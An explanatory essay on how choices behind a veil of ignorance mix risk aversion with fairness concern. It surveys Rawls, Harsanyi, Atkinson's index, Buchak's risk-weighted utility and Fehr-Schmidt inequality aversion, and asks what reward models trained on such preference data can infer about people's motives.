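# Separating risk aversion from fairness concern when eliciting values for AI

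## Why one choice can have two motives

Researchers who study justice often ask people how to divide something before anyone knows who will get which share. Some AI researchers now ask the same kind of question, hoping to find principles for AI systems that people with different interests could accept. A person who chooses the division that gives the most to whoever ends up worst-off may think it is the fair one, or may simply worry about ending up worst-off themselves. Because either motive can lead to the same choice, researchers can't infer the motive from the choice alone.

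Even a simple choice can produce this problem. Suppose two strangers are about to divide some money, and a coin flip will decide who gets which share. Before the flip, one of them chooses between two divisions. In the first, the winner gets 12 and the loser gets 0. In the second, both get 4. The first division has a higher total (12 against 8) and gives the chooser more on average (6 against 4).

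Ines chooses 4 for herself and 4 for the stranger because she does not want to go home with nothing, and she will give up 2 on average to rule that out. The stranger's result does not affect her choice. Tom also chooses 4 and 4. He doesn't mind gambling, but he dislikes any outcome in which one person has 12 and the other has nothing, even if he is the one with 12. An experimenter who records only their choices cannot tell these motives apart.

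Ines and Tom choose differently when the situation changes a little. If there is no stranger and each is offered a sure 4 or a coin flip for 12 or 0, Ines keeps the 4 and Tom flips. If each divides money between two other people and gets no share, Tom still picks 4 and 4, while Ines faces no risk and has no reason to turn down the larger total. If the two shares are tied together, so that heads gives both people 12 and tails gives both nothing, the outcome is risky but the shares are always equal, so Ines objects and Tom does not.

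Most people presumably have some mixture of Ines's and Tom's motives, which leaves open how much each motive contributed to the choice. A choice of 12 and 0 is no easier to interpret. The person may enjoy a gamble, care about the total, or dislike the gap but not enough to give something up to close it.

### The basic terms

Ines and Tom choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, which means they choose among distributions without knowing which position will be theirs. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own status, gender, ethnicity or idea of a good life. People who don't know which share will be theirs can't tilt the rule towards it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) proposed the veil as one of three ways to find principles for AI when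 people disagree about morality. He thought it plausible that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and open to human control, with its benefits spread widely. DeepMind researchers later used the veil in experiments.

But the veil removes only one kind of self-interest. Ines cannot favour her own position, since she doesn't know it, but she is still looking after only herself, so her choice is impartial in effect but not in motive. The rule people most often associate with Rawls, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst-off position is best, which here is 4 and 4. A person can follow maximin as a principle of justice or out of extreme personal caution.

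*Risk aversion* is the preference for a surer outcome for oneself over a gamble with a higher average payoff. Anyone who buys house insurance for more than the average loss displays it. *Fairness concern* means caring how outcomes or chances are shared among people, apart from one's own payoff. The kind economists model most often is *inequality aversion*, a willingness to give up payoff for a more equal distribution. This is Tom's motive in the story.

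Inequality aversion is narrower than fairness, though, and the two can conflict. If the stranger had earned the money by an afternoon's work, many people would call an equal division unfair because the stranger deserves more. Differences in need can also make an equal division unfair. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, describe a model by Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon in which moving income from a less needy person to a needier one is an improvement when both start with the same income, even though it makes their incomes less equal.

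The coin also gives both strangers the same chance at the 12, so the unequal division treats them alike before the flip. Economists call equality of chances *ex ante* fairness and equality of results *ex post* fairness. A person who cares deeply about equal chances but not at all about equal results has no objection to 12 and 0, and it would be a mistake to record that person as indifferent to fairness.

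### One formula, two readings

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a curve that converts income into value, or *utility*. For a cautious person the curve flattens as income rises: the step from 10,000 to 20,000 adds more value than the step from 40,000 to 50,000. A gamble's value is then the average of the values of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The most common version of the curve has constant relative risk aversion:

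u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is income and γ (gamma) is the coefficient of *relative risk aversion*, which measures how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. When γ is 0, the curve is a straight line and the person is neutral to risk. Higher values mean more caution. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm of c replaces it. The aversion is called "constant" because a person with this curve who turns down a gamble will also turn it down with every payoff multiplied by ten.

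If the coefficient is 2, the formula reduces to u(c) = −1/c. (The values are negative, but only their order and spacing matter.) Suppose this person has an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 50,000. The two outcomes have values of −0.0001 and −0.00002, which average −0.00006. A sure income of 1/0.00006, or about 16,667, has the same value. Economists call this income the *certainty equivalent* of the gamble. The gamble's average income is 30,000, so the person would give up more than 13,000 of it to avoid the uncertainty.

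In 1970 the British economist Atkinson used the same mathematics to measure inequality, and he wanted to make the value judgement behind the measure explicit. *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) explains that he imagined an independent judge who looks at a whole distribution of incomes, and modelled the judge's aversion to inequality on relative risk aversion. Suppose one person has 10,000 and another has 50,000. Neither faces any risk, because both incomes are already known. The judge asks what income, if both people had it, would be just as good as the current distribution. With an inequality-aversion coefficient of 2, the answer is 16,667.

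The arithmetic is identical, but the one-half is now a share of the population instead of the probability of an outcome. Atkinson's index of inequality is the proportion by which this equal income falls short of the average, here 1 − 16,667/30,000, or 0.44. This means the judge would accept losing 44% of all income if the rest were shared equally.

Other coefficients give other figures for the same pair of incomes, and each figure has both readings:

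| Coefficient | Sure income as good as the gamble, or equal income as good as the unequal pair | Atkinson's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 22,361 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 16,667 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 11,887 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10,801 | 0.64 |

As the coefficient grows, the values in the middle column fall towards 10,000, the lower of the two incomes. The limiting case is maximin, which can also be read as the rule of either a gambler who considers only the worst outcome or a judge who considers only the poorest person.

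Atkinson offered a thought experiment to help people pick a coefficient for the judge. Someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and people decide how much may leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. In Creedy's example, the richer person has twice the income of the poorer. A judge with a coefficient of 1 accepts a leak of up to 50 cents per dollar, and a judge with a coefficient of 0.2 accepts up to 13 cents. If the incomes are 50,000 and 10,000 and the coefficient is 2, the judge accepts the transfer even if only 4 cents of each dollar arrive. The gambler with the same coefficient would make the same exchange privately, as very expensive insurance, giving up a dollar in the lucky outcome to have 4 cents more in the unlucky one.

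None of this depends on the particular formula. Atkinson's article appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* as one by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on how to tell which of two gambles is riskier, and Gajdos and Weymark set out how closely the two match. Moving money from a poorer person to a richer one widens the gap between them without changing the average income, and every inequality-averse judge likes the result less. If the same figures are prizes in a lottery, the change spreads the prizes out around the same average, and every risk-averse gambler likes that less too. Whenever two distributions have the same average, all inequality-averse judges agree on how to rank them exactly when all risk-averse gamblers do.

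A formula that weights incomes by their rank, like the one behind the Gini index, does not separate the two motives either, because the same weighted sum is the certainty equivalent in the economist Menahem Yaari's theory of risk.

For many purposes, the coefficient's double meaning is harmless, even convenient. It can only describe an attitude to risk when a person gambles alone, and it describes a judgement about other people's incomes when a judge with no stake ranks them. (The judge's reasons may still be ambiguous. The judge may think that an extra dollar does a rich person less good, or may hold a prioritarian principle and give extra weight to the worse-off whatever good the dollar does.) The double meaning becomes a problem when one choice involves both a personal stake and other people, as it does behind the veil of ignorance. Suppose someone behind the veil regards a society where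 both people have 16,667 as just as good as one where they have 10,000 and 50,000. A coefficient of 2 fits that choice, but we can't tell from the choice whether the coefficient reflects risk aversion, concern for fairness, or both.

Economists have sometimes merged the two attitudes on purpose. *Siblings, not triplets*, a paper on how to weigh the future costs of climate change, points out that the standard model uses a single number to represent aversion to risk, aversion to inequality between people, and willingness to shift consumption over time. A person can hold these attitudes to different degrees, so an analyst who applies the standard model to choices from behind the veil assumes away the difference between Ines and Tom before looking at any data.

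### What an AI system could learn from the choice

AI developers collect very large numbers of choices of this general form as *preference data*, which are records of which of two or more options people chose. Usually, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, explains that raters are asked to compare answers because a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better.

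A *reward model* is a model that learns from such records to predict people's choices. It gives each option a score, which developers use to train the AI system towards high-scoring behaviour. The usual method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays out, assumes that each option has a hidden strength. The probability that a rater prefers option A to option B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If three raters in four chose 4 and 4 over 12 and 0, the ratio of the fitted strengths would be 3 to 1. The score is the natural logarithm of the strength, so 4 and 4 would score about 1.1 points higher.

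That difference in scores is a fair summary of what the raters did, but it doesn't show why they did it. The record would fit a score that rises with the smallest share, one that falls as the gap between the shares grows, or one that falls as the rater's own risk grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that comparisons do not settle the explanation outside the cases the data cover. The ambiguity hardly matters as long as the AI system faces only coin flips between strangers, because every explanation that fits the record yields the same advice.

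The motive behind a choice matters when the system faces a different kind of decision. Suppose Tom asks an assistant how to invest savings that are his alone. An assistant trained to treat his choice of 4 and 4 as caution will steer him to a deposit account he doesn't want. Or suppose a charity asks the assistant to divide a grant among villages whose circumstances it already knows. No lottery is involved, so Ines's motive gives no guidance on how to divide the grant. An assistant trained to treat her choice as a preference for equality, which she never had, will still give up some of the total good to make the shares more equal.

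The same kind of mistake can arise wherever two explanations fit one set of choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. A healthcare assistant could conclude that the patient values a say in the treatment, or that the patient likes family doctors. Only the second conclusion would keep the patient away from a specialist who explains things well. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a stated preference for cream cheese over Brie fits a liking for affordable things and a liking for American things equally well.

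Fear and fairness are harder to separate than these, because both are real reasons rather than accidents of the data, and Ines and Tom would each stand by theirs. The two reasons differ in how much authority they have over other people. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on a distinction between disagreements in which nobody is at fault and those in which one side seems to be wrong. On most views, nobody is at fault when two people take different risks with their own money. But people who disagree about whether a stranger may be left with nothing usually think that one of them is mistaken. A developer looking for principles to govern how an AI system treats everyone needs evidence about the moral disagreement, and the choice of 4 and 4 mixes it with evidence about personal taste.

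Gabriel lists several reasons not to align AI directly with the preferences people reveal in their choices. Such preferences can be irrational, misinformed or malicious, and people who have lived with poverty or discrimination may have learned to want too little. Ines's choice has none of these faults, since she understood the options, wished nobody harm and chose what suited her. Her choice is good evidence of how she would like an assistant to handle her own money, but weak evidence of how she thinks it should divide money among other people.

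## What Harsanyi and Rawls thought a choice behind the veil shows

The economist John Harsanyi would have given Ines's choice more moral authority. He described a choice behind a veil in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls had published on the idea, and he thought such a choice could be a moral judgement even if the chooser cared only about herself. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gave the example of a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official at best under socialism. That is only a personal preference, but if the man chose between the systems without knowing his place in either, Harsanyi argued, most of us would admit that he was making a moral judgement.

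On this view, the veil makes the choice moral even if the chooser is self-interested. Rawls also assumed self-interested choosers, but he and Harsanyi disagreed about how a rational person would choose behind the veil. Much of their disagreement was about risk.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's chooser, whom later writers call the *impartial observer*, compares possible societies of n people. She assumes that she has the same chance, 1/n, of taking each person's place. She then works out how good each place would be for the person in it, using that person's tastes and not her own. (To judge a menu full of fish for a student dormitory, Harsanyi pointed out, we have to ask whether the students like fish.) Finally, she averages the utilities, each weighted by its probability, as standard *expected utility* theory requires:

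(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

The right-hand side is the society's average utility. A rational, self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone will therefore rank societies exactly as a utilitarian who wants the highest average utility would.

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates what this implies with two policies. Under one, 1% of people have a utility of 7, 29% have 6, 50% have 4, and 20% are scraping by at 1. Under the other, everyone has 4. The observer slightly prefers the unequal policy because its average is 4.01, and she has no further objection to leaving a fifth of the population at 1.

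These figures are utilities, not incomes, so they already include any caution about money. If Ines's utility rises steeply up to 4 and slowly after that, an observer who imagines being Ines will take this into account. Harsanyi's model thus represents risk aversion in the shape of each person's utility curve. It represents fairness only through the equal chance of being anyone, and it leaves out Tom's dislike of the gap between 12 and 0.

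Ines also differs from Harsanyi's observer in how she values the two positions. She uses her own risk-averse utility curve for both, whereas the observer would value the stranger's position with the stranger's curve, and the stranger may like taking risks. An experimenter who hides people's positions and asks what they want for themselves is therefore asking a different question from Harsanyi's.

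### A theorem without a veil

Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, the *aggregation theorem*, which involves no veil and no observer. Greaves sets out its three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, for each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person must obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Second, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall must obey the same axioms. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it must be better overall. (Economists call this an *ex ante* Pareto principle.) If all three conditions hold, the overall ranking can be expressed as a sum of individual utilities.

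The conditions rule out both kinds of fairness concern, even though they look harmless. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann and Bob win or lose. In the first lottery, both win on heads and both lose on tails. In the second, only Ann wins on heads and only Bob wins on tails. Each of them has a one-half chance of winning in either lottery, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them and, by the unanimity condition, equally good overall. Tom, who cares about *ex post* fairness, would disagree, because the second lottery always produces one winner and one loser.

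The expected utility axioms, applied to the overall ranking, exclude *ex ante* fairness in much the same way. If giving a prize to Ann is as good as giving it to Bob, the axioms imply that flipping a coin to decide who gets it is equally good. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin flip is better than giving Ann the prize outright, because it gives Bob a fair chance.

The theorem shows what a ranking must look like once we have agreed to leave fairness concerns out. We therefore can't use it to determine whether people have those concerns, or whether they should.

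### Rawls's case for maximin

Rawls called his version of the choice behind the veil the *original position*. The people in it, whom he called the parties, choose principles once and for all for the basic institutions of their society. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and then accept the *difference principle*, which allows inequalities in income and wealth only when these improve the position of the worst-off. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) described these principles as the maximin solution to the problem of justice.

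Rawls did not think maximin was a sensible rule for gambles in general. He gave a counterexample, a choice between a gamble that pays either 0 or n and another that pays either 1/n or 1. Someone who follows maximin takes the second gamble however large n is. When n is 1,000, this means turning down a chance of 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls accepted that this becomes irrational at some point. But he thought maximin was reasonable in a few unusual situations, including the original position.

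One reason is that the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities. They don't know what kind of society they live in, let alone where they stand in it. Harsanyi's equal chances come from the rule that we should treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no evidence. Rawls considered this rule too weak a basis for a decision that the parties must be able to justify to their descendants.

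Rawls also suggested that the principle of utility might, under some conditions, permit serious violations of some people's liberty, perhaps even serfdom or slavery, because others would gain more than those people lost. The parties could not accept such a result. His own principles guarantee them a satisfactory minimum, and they care little about what they might gain above it.

Rawls also argued from the *strains of commitment*. The parties are making an agreement, and people who make an agreement in good faith must expect to be able to keep it even if things turn out as badly as possible for them. Someone who agreed to the principle of utility might later have to permanently give up her freedom so that others could have more. Rawls doubted that anyone could honestly promise to accept this. The argument doesn't depend on the parties being cautious, since even a keen gambler who would stake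 all her savings at good odds may be unable to promise sincerely that she will accept servitude if she loses.

Rawls denied assuming that people are extremely averse to risk, though critics have often read him that way. He had the veil hide the parties' own attitudes to risk from them so that principles of justice would not depend on anyone's taste for gambling or safety. He thought he had to show that his principles were rational for anyone whose aversion to uncertainty was within the normal range when their fundamental interests were at stake. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) went further and separated maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. He called them "two very different things" and offered reasons for the standard that did not rely on the rule.

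Rawls's denial is less clear-cut than it sounds, because elsewhere in *A Theory of Justice* he remarked that any normal person would be highly averse to risk in the original position, perhaps so averse that a utilitarian who took this into account would end up close to the difference principle. He seems to regard this caution as a reasonable response to enormous stakes, not a quirk of personality. The two are different, but an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which one produced it.

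Rawls also did not think the parties chose maximin because they cared about fairness. He stipulated that they are not envious, take no interest in one another's interests, and want as much as they can get for themselves. In this respect they resemble Ines more than Tom. For Rawls, the fairness lies in the conditions under which they choose.

The people in Rawls's original position are imaginary, and he warned that when real people try to put themselves in it, their own inclinations and aversions will influence them. His reasons for maximin also don't apply to the choice between (12, 0) and (4, 4), because the chooser knows the odds, can live with getting nothing, and has no lifelong commitment to keep. If she picks (4, 4), she isn't following Rawls's argument.

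### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi thought maximin was a terrible rule for any decision. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago to take the better job, and there is a tiny chance that the plane will crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so maximin requires you to stay, however small the risk and however much you want the Chicago job. It would also forbid you from ever crossing a street, because you might be hit by a car.

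The air travel example fails as an objection to Rawls, because he had already conceded that maximin is a poor guide in ordinary life, and air travellers have good evidence about the odds. Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to dismiss. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another example, a society can spend spare resources on either an exceptionally gifted mathematics student or a person with a severe intellectual disability, whose training would bring only trivial improvements. The principle again gives the worse-off person absolute priority, however small their gain and however large the other person's loss.

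Rawls answered that maximin applies to the basic structure of society and not to small decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi called this answer "singularly inept". He said his examples did not depend on scale, because a whole country must also decide whether to spend its medical budget on the patients who would benefit most or on the sickest. He asked how many people a situation must involve before the basic principles of morality change.

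Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two bets, one that pays 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays 100 dollars if that candidate loses. It would be silly to refuse both. If you pick the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and if you pick the second, you are acting as if the chance is even or lower. In the same way, he argued, people who follow maximin act as if they are almost certain to be the worst-off person in society, which they have no reason to believe.

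Rawls wanted the chooser to have good grounds for the probabilities, and the bet shows only that we can describe a choice with them. Harsanyi gave a better answer in a footnote, where he said that the equal chances need not be an estimate of anything, because they can express the moral principle that everyone's interests count the same. But then the equal chances are themselves a moral assumption. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, draws a similar conclusion about the whole dispute. He thinks Harsanyi and Rawls built different moral ideals into their versions of the veil, and that people have mistaken this for a technical disagreement about decision theory. He takes Harsanyi's ideal to be impersonality and Rawls's to be a combination of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

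### Maximin as extreme caution

Harsanyi's observer can end up choosing as maximin requires if the people she imagines being are cautious enough. Suppose everyone has the utility curve with constant relative risk aversion, with a coefficient γ above 1. The observer's certainty equivalent for a society with incomes c₁ to cₙ is then

CE = [(1/n) Σ cᵢ^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

Let m be the lowest income, and let k be the number of people who have it. If we take m outside the brackets, we get

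CE = m × [(1/n) Σ (cᵢ/m)^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

Each person with the lowest income adds 1 to the sum, whatever γ is. For everyone else, cᵢ/m is greater than 1, so their terms approach zero as γ grows and the power 1−γ becomes more negative. The quantity in brackets therefore approaches k/n. Because k/n is positive and the outer power, 1/(1−γ), approaches zero, the bracket raised to that power approaches 1, and the certainty equivalent approaches m.

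An observer must be very risk-averse to come near this limit. Suppose nine people in ten have an income of 50,000 and one in ten has 10,000, and the alternative is for everyone to have 11,000. Maximin favours the alternative. An observer with a coefficient of 2 rejects it, because she values the unequal society at about 35,700. That value falls to about 17,700 with a coefficient of 5 and about 12,900 with 10. She agrees with maximin only when her coefficient exceeds about 25. If just one person in a thousand has the low income, she needs a coefficient of more than 73, whereas maximin favours the alternative however rare the low income is.

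A single choice that agrees with maximin is therefore poor evidence that someone follows it. Anyone with a coefficient of 1 or more would choose 4 and 4 over 12 and 0, as would many people with lower coefficients. To tell maximin from ordinary risk aversion, an experimenter has to offer choices where one option makes the worst position only slightly better and everyone else much worse off.

### Do lotteries measure welfare?

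Harsanyi derived utilities from people's choices among lotteries, using a method that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s. If a person is indifferent between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 12 or 0, the method puts the utility of 4 halfway between those of 0 and 12. Rawls complained that such numbers mostly reflect people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance.

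Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to risk reflect how much the outcomes matter to them. Someone might make a bad bet, such as paying 5 dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 dollars, because the 1,000 dollars matter enormously to them and the 5 dollars hardly at all. If a young woman would take large financial risks to go to university, he argued, she wants to go very badly, and a just society should give weight to that.

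The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a more careful version of the complaint. The lottery numbers correctly rank outcomes by how good they are for a person. But many other sets of numbers give the same ranking, and Harsanyi gave no reason to think that the lottery numbers are the ones that measure how much better one outcome is than another.

Suppose, for example, that welfare can be measured and that each person is cautious about risks to welfare itself, so that the lottery method gives each person a utility equal to the square root of their welfare. In one society, one person has a welfare of 100 and another has 0, while in a second society both have 36. Total welfare is 100 in the first and 72 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first. The lottery utilities add up to 10 in the first and 12 in the second, so Harsanyi's observer prefers the second. Adding square roots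 gives extra weight to the worse-off, which philosophers would call a prioritarian principle. Here that extra weight comes entirely from people's caution about their own lives.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no exact meaning when used to compare the sizes of differences. She compares them to "big" as applied to cube-shaped packages. Everyone can tell which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" might mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. On this account, Harsanyi proposed a way to make a vague word precise, rather than confusing lottery utility with well-being. He then showed that utilitarianism, understood in that way, follows from his assumptions. If Greaves is right, it makes no sense to ask whether lottery utility "really" measures well-being, because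 there is no further fact to discover.

Her defence depends on what the word means, and it doesn't change the difference between Ines and Tom. Whatever we call the lottery numbers, we can still ask whether someone dividing money among others chooses the division with the highest total of those numbers, and Tom often won't.

### When people differ about risk

Harsanyi's approach can, oddly, favor the more cautious of two people even when neither faces any risk. Suppose the observer thinks that having 12 would be equally good whether she were Ines or Tom, and that having 0 would be equally bad. Because she applies expected utility to every lottery, she must also think that a coin flip for 12 or 0 is equally good as Ines or as Tom. But Ines prefers a sure 4 to the coin flip, and Tom prefers the coin flip to a sure 4, so a sure 4 must be better for Ines than for Tom. If both have nothing and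 there is only one payment of 4 to give, the observer must give it to Ines.

In 2010 the economists Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii, Ben Polak and Zvi Safra published a more general version of the observer theorem that avoids this. Harsanyi's observer treats all risks alike. It makes no difference to her whether she ends up with nothing because she turned out to be an unlucky person or because the person she turned out to be lost a coin flip. Grant and his co-authors separated the two risks. They called the risk of being one person or another "accidents of birth", and the risks that people face in the course of their lives "life chances". Their observer still accepts each person's own preferences about life chances when she imagines being that person, and she still follows expected utility when only her identity is uncertain. But she may dislike one kind of risk more than the other. She then ranks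 societies by

V = Σ zᵢ φᵢ(Uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the observer's chance of being person i, and Uᵢ is that person's own expected utility from the lottery the society faces. The increasing function φᵢ (phi) converts Uᵢ into the observer's evaluation. If every φᵢ is a straight line, the formula gives Harsanyi's result, except that some people may count more than others.

A curved φ accommodates Diamond's objection about fair chances. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 1 with the prize and 0 without it, and φ is the square root for both. If the prize goes to Ann, the observer has an equal chance of being Ann, with a utility of 1, or Bob, with a utility of 0, so V is 0.5. If Ann and Bob flip a coin for it, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so V is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. The observer therefore prefers the coin flip, while Harsanyi's observer would be indifferent.

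Because the curves can differ between people, the new observer can also say that 4 benefits Ines and Tom equally and that she would rather face the coin flip as Tom. Ines's caution is then no longer a reason to give her the money.

The theorem still doesn't identify the observer's motive. Her curve may bend because she thinks unequal life chances are unfair or because she is afraid of being born unlucky, and the formula is the same in both cases. The formula also leaves out Tom's concern about results. Ann and Bob each have an expected utility of 0.5 whether they win and lose together or one wins whenever the other loses, so V does not change.

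That leaves open whose attitude to risk should count behind the veil. Harsanyi judged each position by the risk attitude of the person who occupies it, while Rawls wanted a choice that did not depend on anyone's particular taste for risk. *On Measuring Welfare 'Behind a Veil of Ignorance'* proposes a method based on vetoes. If every member of society may veto the acceptance of an income distribution, the result is maximin. If every member may instead veto its rejection, the result is the geometric mean of the incomes, which is also the certainty equivalent for someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. The same people, with the same attitudes to risk, can thus support very different principles depending on whether they may veto acceptance or rejection.

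### Buchak's argument

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that ethics, not personal taste, determines the right attitude to risk behind the veil. Her argument relies on her own theory of rational choice, *risk-weighted expected utility*. In the standard theory, a rational person can be cautious only if their utility curve flattens. Buchak adds a separate function, r(p), for the weight a person gives to a benefit that arrives with probability p. To evaluate a gamble, the person starts with the utility of the worst result, which is the least they can get, and adds each further gain in utility multiplied by the weight for the chance of getting at least that much.

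Take the unequal policy that left a fifth of the population at 1. Everyone gets at least that much. Someone behind the veil has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. If r(p) = p², the weights for these chances are 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the value of the policy is

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001

The policy that gives everyone 4 is now clearly better, which reverses the average utilitarian's ranking. If r(p) = p, the formula gives average utility again. If r(p) is 0 for every probability below 1, it gives maximin. Buchak regards a wide range of functions between these extremes as rational.

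Because reasonable people differ this much, Buchak needs a way to decide which function we should use behind the veil. She looks at how we choose for other people when we don't know what risks they would take. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You could reasonably pick either for yourself. Buchak says you should pick ice for your acquaintance, and that people could criticise you for picking heat even if it worked.

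She thinks attitudes to risk differ from other tastes in this respect. If you're buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether they like chocolate or vanilla, you might go by what most people prefer. But if you learned that most people would risk the heat, you still wouldn't be entitled to impose that risk on someone who might be in the minority. When we choose for others, she concludes, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude unless we know they would accept more risk.

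Behind the veil, nobody knows anyone's attitude to risk, so Buchak applies the same standard there. The resulting principle, which Buchak calls *relative prioritarianism*, gives everyone some weight but gives more to people who rank lower in a distribution. It is less extreme than maximin because it is unreasonable to think only about the worst case, as someone does who never leaves the house for fear of an accident. Its supporters' reason for helping the worse-off is that those people's claims come first, so they need not think inequality is bad in itself. Buchak (2023) later presented it as an alternative to the usual prioritarian view, in which priority depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms rather than on their rank.

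If Buchak is right, a cautious choice can have a motive that neither Ines nor Tom has. Someone may be happy to gamble with her own money and have no objection to unequal results, but still choose 4 and 4 for two strangers because she thinks she has no right to gamble on their behalf. A researcher could easily mistake that choice for inequality aversion.

In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Jacob Nebel (2020) argues that Buchak's method, when extended to policies with uncertain results, recommends choices that go against everyone's preferences. For example, suppose again that r(p) = p². Under one policy, Ann gets a coin flip for 4 or 0 and Bob gets 10. Under another, Ann gets 1.1 for sure and Bob gets 10.1. Ann values the coin flip at only 0.25 × 4 = 1, so both of them prefer the second policy. Someone behind the veil, however, sees the first policy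 as a one-half chance of 10, a one-quarter chance of 4 and a one-quarter chance of 0. She values it at 0.5625 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.75 and the second policy at 1.1 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.35, so she chooses the first policy, against both Ann's and Bob's preferences.

Nebel also argues that the method can recommend choices that are guaranteed to produce a worse distribution. Suppose a coin flip decides whether Ann and Bob get 2.5 each or one of them gets 10 and the other 0. With the same function, each of these distributions has a value of 2.5. But from behind the veil, the whole gamble has a value of only 1.875, so the chooser would rather give both people 2.4 for certain, even though she values that distribution less than either one the coin could produce. These problems are serious for a principle meant to guide policy, since the results of real policies are nearly always uncertain. They weaken Buchak's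 observation about the painful shoulder less, because it does not depend on her formula.

Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticizes Buchak's argument from a Rawlsian position. Like Harsanyi, Buchak assumes that people behind the veil reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman replies that they would need information to reason this way, and that giving it to them conflicts with the ideal of impartiality the veil is meant to express. He allows that her principle may suit some questions about distribution, but not Rawls's question of how to design the basic institutions of a society.

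## Models of inequality aversion and what choices can identify

Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak all asked how a person ought to choose behind the veil. To find out why a particular person chose 4 and 4, we need a formula for Tom's dislike of the gap as well as the one for Ines's caution. We can then ask which choices would give *identification*, meaning that the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for the strength of each motive. A few lines of algebra show why choices behind an ordinary veil don't give identification.

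### Three formulas

Most economists write Tom's motive the way Fehr and Schmidt did in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They wanted to explain why people who insist on a fairly even split when two of them bargain will put up with very uneven results in a competitive market. They supposed that some people are selfish and that others dislike unequal payoffs. If someone who dislikes them gets x while one other person gets y, her utility is

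U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Each dollar of the gap between her payoff and the other person's lowers her utility by α (alpha) when she is behind and by β (beta) when she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assumed that β lies between 0 and 1. A person with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to the other person. With a β of 1, she would throw a dollar away to reduce her lead by a dollar, which they found very implausible. They put no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other person's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

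In a larger group, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the results, and she doesn't mind gaps between other people. This seriously limits the formula's use for a *planner*, a person who chooses for others and whose own payoff does not depend on the choice. Suppose a planner gets nothing and divides money between two strangers. Under the formula, she prefers 4 and 4 to 12 and 0 only because she is less far behind on average, and she would be happier if both strangers got nothing. Tom chose 4 and 4 for a quite different reason.

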